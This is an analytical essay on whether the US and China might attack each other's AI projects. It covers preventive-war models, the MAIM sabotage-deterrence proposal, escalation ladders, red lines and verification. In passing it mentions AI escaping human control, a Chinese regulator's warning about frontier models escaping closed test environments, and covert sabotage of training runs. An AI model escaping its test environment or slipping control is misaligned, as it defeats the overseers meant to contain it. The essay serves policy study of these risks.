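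The model offers an explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because a state with a monopoly feels safe. That state has more to lose from waiting because it is so far ahead. Suppose a follower would have a 20% chance of winning a war against the leader today, but 50% once it also has AGI. The leader gains by attacking now if its losses from war are below 7, compared with 4 for a state in an even contest. The leader has also seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to go to war based on a forecast. If this is right, an American attack on a China that was catching up is at least as worrying as a Chinese attack on a leading United States.

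*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives more reasons to doubt that either would happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials who have never dealt with it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over something that looks harmless.

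They still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, particularly if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. The crisis shows that American leaders would risk nuclear war over a shift in power. But Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and a clear demand to make. The Soviet Union could meet it by taking the missiles home, in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey. A government alarmed by a rival's AI might have no such evidence to show its allies and no equally simple demand to make.

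Michael Mazarr argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The lack of a stopping point therefore has two opposite effects. It removes the cap on *p*′, which gives a rival more reason to attack, but it also removes the event that would signal when to attack. Israel could treat work on a warhead as a warning. In AI, each new model resembles the last one and is sold to banks and hospitals, so a rival's leader would have to decide to attack a nuclear power without a clear event to prompt the decision. Most leaders would probably put it off. This reason for delay would disappear if the target's progress suddenly became both obvious and very fast, and by then an attack might be too late.

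A war that begins over another dispute may be a greater danger than a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win. One may not know that the other has already broken into its networks. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such a mistake. In a crisis there, a leader who already feared falling behind in AI would have another reason not to back down.

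States can also make an attack less likely to work. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and protecting data centres, and they also recommend building spare ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. In the model, such measures raise *p*, the rising state's chance of surviving a war today. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.65, an attack would no longer be worthwhile, even with *p*′ at 0.7.

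### China's bomb, 1963–64

By the early 1960s American officials knew that China, then hostile to the United States, was working on a nuclear weapon. China had no intention of stopping short of one, and President Kennedy was deeply worried. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban treaty, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington also studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

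In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance very little, because American forces would remain vastly superior and Chinese leaders would know it. He also argued that bombing would probably only delay the programme, and that American intelligence might not have found all the important plants. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they remained willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later.

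American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that it used uranium-235. A strike would have been risky because the analysts had misjudged which plants mattered most.

The United States didn't attack China's nuclear programme, although China offered no stopping point and could not retaliate against American cities. On a simple reading of the commitment problem, those conditions favoured an attack. American planners held back mainly because they expected *p*′ to be only slightly higher than *p*. China would need many years to build missiles that could reach the continental United States, and it didn't deploy them until the early 1980s. Lyndon Johnson also had a political reason for caution, since he was running for election as the more careful candidate. In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union sounded out American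 officials about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but it didn't attack either.

These decisions count against the idea that a state with nowhere to stop will be attacked for that reason alone. They are less reassuring when a rival expects a huge shift in power. By 1964 American officials had nearly twenty years' experience of nuclear weapons and could judge what a few Chinese bombs would change. No government has that experience with superintelligence, so a planner would have much less evidence for arguing that a rival's breakthrough would change little.

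### Chip export controls

So far, American pressure on Chinese AI has mostly consisted of trade restrictions. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

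The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Slowing China looks safer to Washington than attacking it. The model supports this view only if the delay is long enough. Spreading a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over four periods removes the leader's reason to attack, but two periods are not enough because each step is still too large.

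From Beijing's perspective, the same controls make China the declining state, because they slow its progress and widen the lead that the United States can expect. Chinese officials also can't tell whether Washington wants a modest lead or a decisive one, since it would restrict chips in either case. The controls may even make a war over Taiwan less damaging to China, which would lose less from the destruction of the island's chip factories if it couldn't buy their best chips anyway.

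Economic pressure has contributed to a war before. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan had reserves for roughly two years, and its leaders decided to fight while they still had fuel. The comparison with chips is loose, because a fleet burns its oil while a data centre can keep using the chips it has. China also makes its own, less advanced chips. Its leaders face much less time pressure than Japan's did, as long as they believe they can eventually catch up.

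Stokes recommends both denying China American technology and opening diplomatic channels with it about AI. These policies would work better together if Beijing knew what it could do to get the technology controls lifted. An offer to relax them in return for a verified limit on training would give China a reason to stop at that limit. If the controls will stay in place whatever China does, it has no such reason, and every month of delay makes the American lead look more like the one China fears.

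## Can threats to sabotage AI projects work if rivals have nowhere to stop?

American export controls slow Chinese AI down, but they don't specify what Beijing would have to do to get them lifted. A government could be more explicit by announcing which AI projects it won't tolerate and threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, proposed a balance of power based on such threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without bringing on its own destruction.

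### What MAIM forbids

Under MAIM, no state may bid for sole control of superintelligence. A state that got far ahead and kept control of its AI could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it is finished. They think the United States and China are already in this position, because each can spy on the other's AI projects and damage them. They hope that adopting MAIM as a policy would make the position less dangerous.

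Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of a forbidden project is an "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they limit the term to fully autonomous research, excluding research in which AI assists people. They see it as the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into dominance, and as a plausible way for everyone to lose control.

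The responses form an escalation ladder. A state starts by spying on the project. It can then sabotage the work covertly, for instance by degrading a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks. If the rival still continues, the state can bomb data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting low on the ladder gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out which methods work.

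Several other measures should keep the balance stable. Governments would explain their escalation ladders in advance and keep discussing what they find intolerable. Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They would also let one another verify, eventually with help from AI, that a data centre was serving only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja want to gain some years for states to negotiate something sturdier, since they don't expect this arrangement to hold off superintelligence forever.

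MAIM is one part of a strategy whose other parts are competing hard in AI and keeping dangerous technology away from terrorists. These aims conflict over security. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, so that rivals could see what the companies were doing and wouldn't need to resort to bombs. But weaker security would also make it easier for terrorists or criminals to steal the weights.

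### Why a threat needs a promise

Schelling argued that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only on someone who expects to be safe if he stops. The same applies to sabotage, because a state that expects to be sabotaged whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to start an intelligence recursion. Let *G* be what it would gain by completing one, *q* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *L* the damage that sabotage does beyond ending the attempt. If the state holds back, there is still a probability *s* that a mistaken or mistrustful rival attacks it and does the same damage. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, and holding back is worth −*sL*. The threat works only if

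(*q* − *s*) × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If *q* is 80%, *L* is 20 and *G* is 50 (invented numbers), racing is worth −6. When *s* is 10%, holding back is worth −2, so the state holds back. Once *s* goes above 30%, the state does better to race, even though the threat against racing has not changed.

In an early critique for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. This amounts to setting *L* close to zero. If *L* is zero, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

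Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose methods less risky than a recursion. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other governments would have ample evidence of its intentions. A stronger reply is that a state could stop short of a recursion without losing its whole programme. It could go on selling its models and improving them with human researchers, but it would need to know where to stop.

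### Drawing the line at automated research

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The target can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the target would gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

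He thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks a clear, monitorable line. Schelling's promise isn't on the list, though Abecassis recommends more research on assurances and inducements.

It is hard to draw a line at automated research because developers approach it gradually. Schelling described a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, each step only slightly different from the last. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect AI developers to behave similarly. In October 2026 OpenAI was still on the permitted side of the line under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because people were directing its agents' research. Outsiders would probably notice nothing unusual on the day people stopped directing it.

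The line also comes late because, as Abecassis points out, a developer can turn a permitted use, such as having agents write software on their own, into a dangerous one almost at once. If governments moved the line back to the abilities that make recursion possible, it would cover a great deal of ordinary work. A developer who only wants an AI that programs better will probably also get one that is better at AI research, and can't predict how much better.

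Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also influence behaviour despite using vague words like "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia can't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague, such as "AGI". They would start with a rough line and refine it in continuing talks. If all else failed, the rival would learn from the first mild attacks that it had gone too far.

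Although the line in each of these examples is blurred at the edge, a state can easily stay well clear of it. Russia can keep its jets at home, and a government that leaves the American grid alone doesn't have to work out how much damage would be too much. A frontier AI developer can't stay clear, because almost every improvement to a general model brings it closer to automating research. The ambiguity therefore endangers states that mean to comply, and in the calculation it raises *s* as well as *q*.

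There may be other lines too. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities alongside autonomous AI research. When a Lawfare podcast interviewer suggested that superhuman skill at cyberattacks or making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered that "it would depend." That may well be right, but a Chinese official couldn't tell from that answer what China was allowed to build.

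### Mistakes and short warnings

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. American analysts could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new model design that let China pull ahead with the chips it already had.

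Arnold expects both kinds of mistake. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but advances in algorithms and the use of data may matter as much. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, so spies have a lot to cover. Each state would also have reason to spread false information that makes its programme look weaker than it is. Spying may also raise tensions, because an agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough can often steal the breakthrough too.

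These uncertainties could reinforce one another. Each government may expect its rival to attack if the rival suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared the same thing, and Mazarr quotes their warning that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Russia, with its weak AI programme, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives frightened states steps to take before going to war. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it is less convincing if a state could instead promise not to attack, as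 Mazarr proposes in his Resilient Equilibrium. An announced threat gives rivals another reason to hide their work, which makes false alarms more likely.

They also disagree about how much warning there would be. Abecassis cites people who think a recursion could finish too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

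A government would have ample time to climb the ladder if a rival's recursion took years, but might not if it took months. Suppose the government needs three months to confirm that a recursion has begun, then six weeks on each of the four rungs above spying to carry out the attack and wait for a response. It finishes the top rung after about nine months. If the recursion takes two years, the government has more than a year to spare. If it takes six months, the rival has superintelligence before the government bombs a data centre, unless earlier sabotage slowed the project down. A government that expected the recursion to take six months would be tempted to skip rungs or to start before it was sure. Either choice would remove much of the safety that the ladder was supposed to provide.

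### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Data centres contain varied equipment belonging to different owners, who could switch the power off when they saw an attack spreading. In the war games Abecassis knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed both projects without stopping them. He admits the sample is small.

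Delaying a state's AI project may not be enough to deter it. If sabotage succeeded only half the time in the earlier calculation, racing would be worth 15 to a state even if holding back were perfectly safe. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten damage of more than 50 instead of 20, which they could hardly do by attacking one AI project. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which makes the state regret it. Punishment would mean attacking power plants or armed forces, with a much greater risk of war.

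Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is very lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and make a company less competitive. Their case is strongest for the next few years, since a government that took the threat seriously would start fixing them now.

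It is also unclear whether a state would dare to carry out the threat, since it would be firing missiles at a data centre over what is currently a normal business activity. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They expect opinion to change once officials understand the stakes, and argue that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion had not changed by September 2026. After the former Obama official Jacob Stokes discussed strikes on Chinese data centres, the German technology site WinFuture covered the idea in *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026).

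Nuclear weapons make the threat of sabotage even less believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague threats deter. If they are right, the American threat should also deter some of the attacks that MAIM relies on.

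Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If those attacks occurred, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

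The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the middle one leaves out the best possible outcome, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack. His second premise would then fail as he defines it, although MAIM would have succeeded completely. The estimate therefore reflects whether sabotage would happen and work more than whether the fear of it would keep the peace.

### Surviving a first strike and making one

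Nuclear deterrence gives leaders time, because a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after almost any attack. A president who receives an unclear warning can wait for a better one. MAIM works only if a state attacks before its rival finishes, so a leader who waits for clearer evidence may act too late. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of the Cold War.

MAIM also differs from Cold War deterrence in requiring each state to leave its AI projects exposed. During the Cold War, each superpower hid its missiles or put them in hardened silos, which made both countries safer by removing the temptation to strike first. Under MAIM, if one state starts building shelters for its chips, its rival has a reason to attack before they are finished. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending the MAIM paper accepts this and suggests that a state could threaten to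 sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Mueller, one of the RAND critics, now favours the Cold War approach, which inspired his and Frelinger's "rideout" strategy.

The pressure to strike first may be weaker than Arnold fears because, as the same commenter notes, sabotaging a rival's data centre wouldn't normally stop the rival from sabotaging one's own. The exception is a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued could then block the attack. A false alarm would be most dangerous in the last few weeks before a state reached that point.

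Hendrycks and Khoja find it unhelpful to compare MAIM with MAD. They argue that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions often fit reality poorly, and that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out an attack. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less encouraging since they made it in September 2025, three months after the first air strikes. Years of threats hadn't stopped Iran from enriching uranium, and a second war followed within eight months of the strikes. Iran's case shows that states will attack a programme they fear, but it gives little reason to think that fear of attack makes a government stop. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

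### Could a threat create the stopping point?

A line may not have to come from the technology, though the argument so far has assumed that it must. Schelling noticed that countries at war often respect limits with no deep technical basis, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, because both sides can recognise them. A total ban on gas is workable because it avoids arguments over how much to allow. The 3.67% cap in the Iran deal was partly a convention of this kind. Nothing special happens to uranium at 3.68%, but inspectors could measure the difference, and everyone knew what it would mean if Iran went over.

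Governments might make an AI limit meaningful in the same way, by agreeing on it and threatening whoever crossed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, proposed something close to this in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see threats as a route to agreement. They doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt without being able to detect and stop violations, and they expect states to develop ways to verify compliance only if they have a strong reason to. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as the limit, the same verification methods would let states commit to an earlier one.

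Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets those inspections by threatening to attack a rival that crosses it. To avoid this problem, the state would have to start with a line whose crossing it could already detect from outside. Abecassis suggests basing the line on chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres, and the draft treaty he later helped write for MIRI takes that approach.

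A red line set earlier in AI development is easier to monitor but harder to threaten war over. The judgements below follow from the warning times and monitoring problems discussed above.

| Line | Can a rival see a violation? | Time left to respond | Is a threat of attack believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre above an agreed size | Yes, during construction | A year or more | Hardly, for a single site |
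| Training a model above an agreed limit | Only with inspections | Weeks to months | Doubtful |
| Fully autonomous AI research | Only with inside information | Perhaps months | More so, since the danger is close |

An American president might well impose sanctions or order covert sabotage if China built one more data centre than a limit allowed, but would not risk nuclear war over it. A violation seen a year before the danger arrives also leaves time for mild measures to work, so the escalation ladder makes more sense at this stage than a few months before superintelligence. However, states would have to give up a lot of harmless computing to stay so far from the danger.

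Threats alone can't create a stable stopping point. They make it riskier for a state to go further, but they can't show that it has stopped or make it safe once it has. Its safety depends on the restraint of the state making the threat, and the American exit from the Iran deal gives China reason to doubt that restraint. Delaney thinks that even a working MAIM regime would last only with sound verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first. Threats could help enforce a limit that inspectors can verify, but they don't clarify one that inspectors can't verify, such as a limit on automated research today.

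### What governments have done

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected MAIM. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in advanced AI, reportedly including how to respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). Its remit could cover threats against foreign projects, but nothing public suggests that it does.

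Chinese officials have started to describe American AI as a danger. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping from closed test environments. But both warnings are about hacking and accidents, whereas MAIM requires Beijing to believe that an American lead could end China's independence and that preventing that lead is worth a serious risk of war.

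The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would be a natural place for the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Neither side has said publicly which AI projects it would regard as intolerable.
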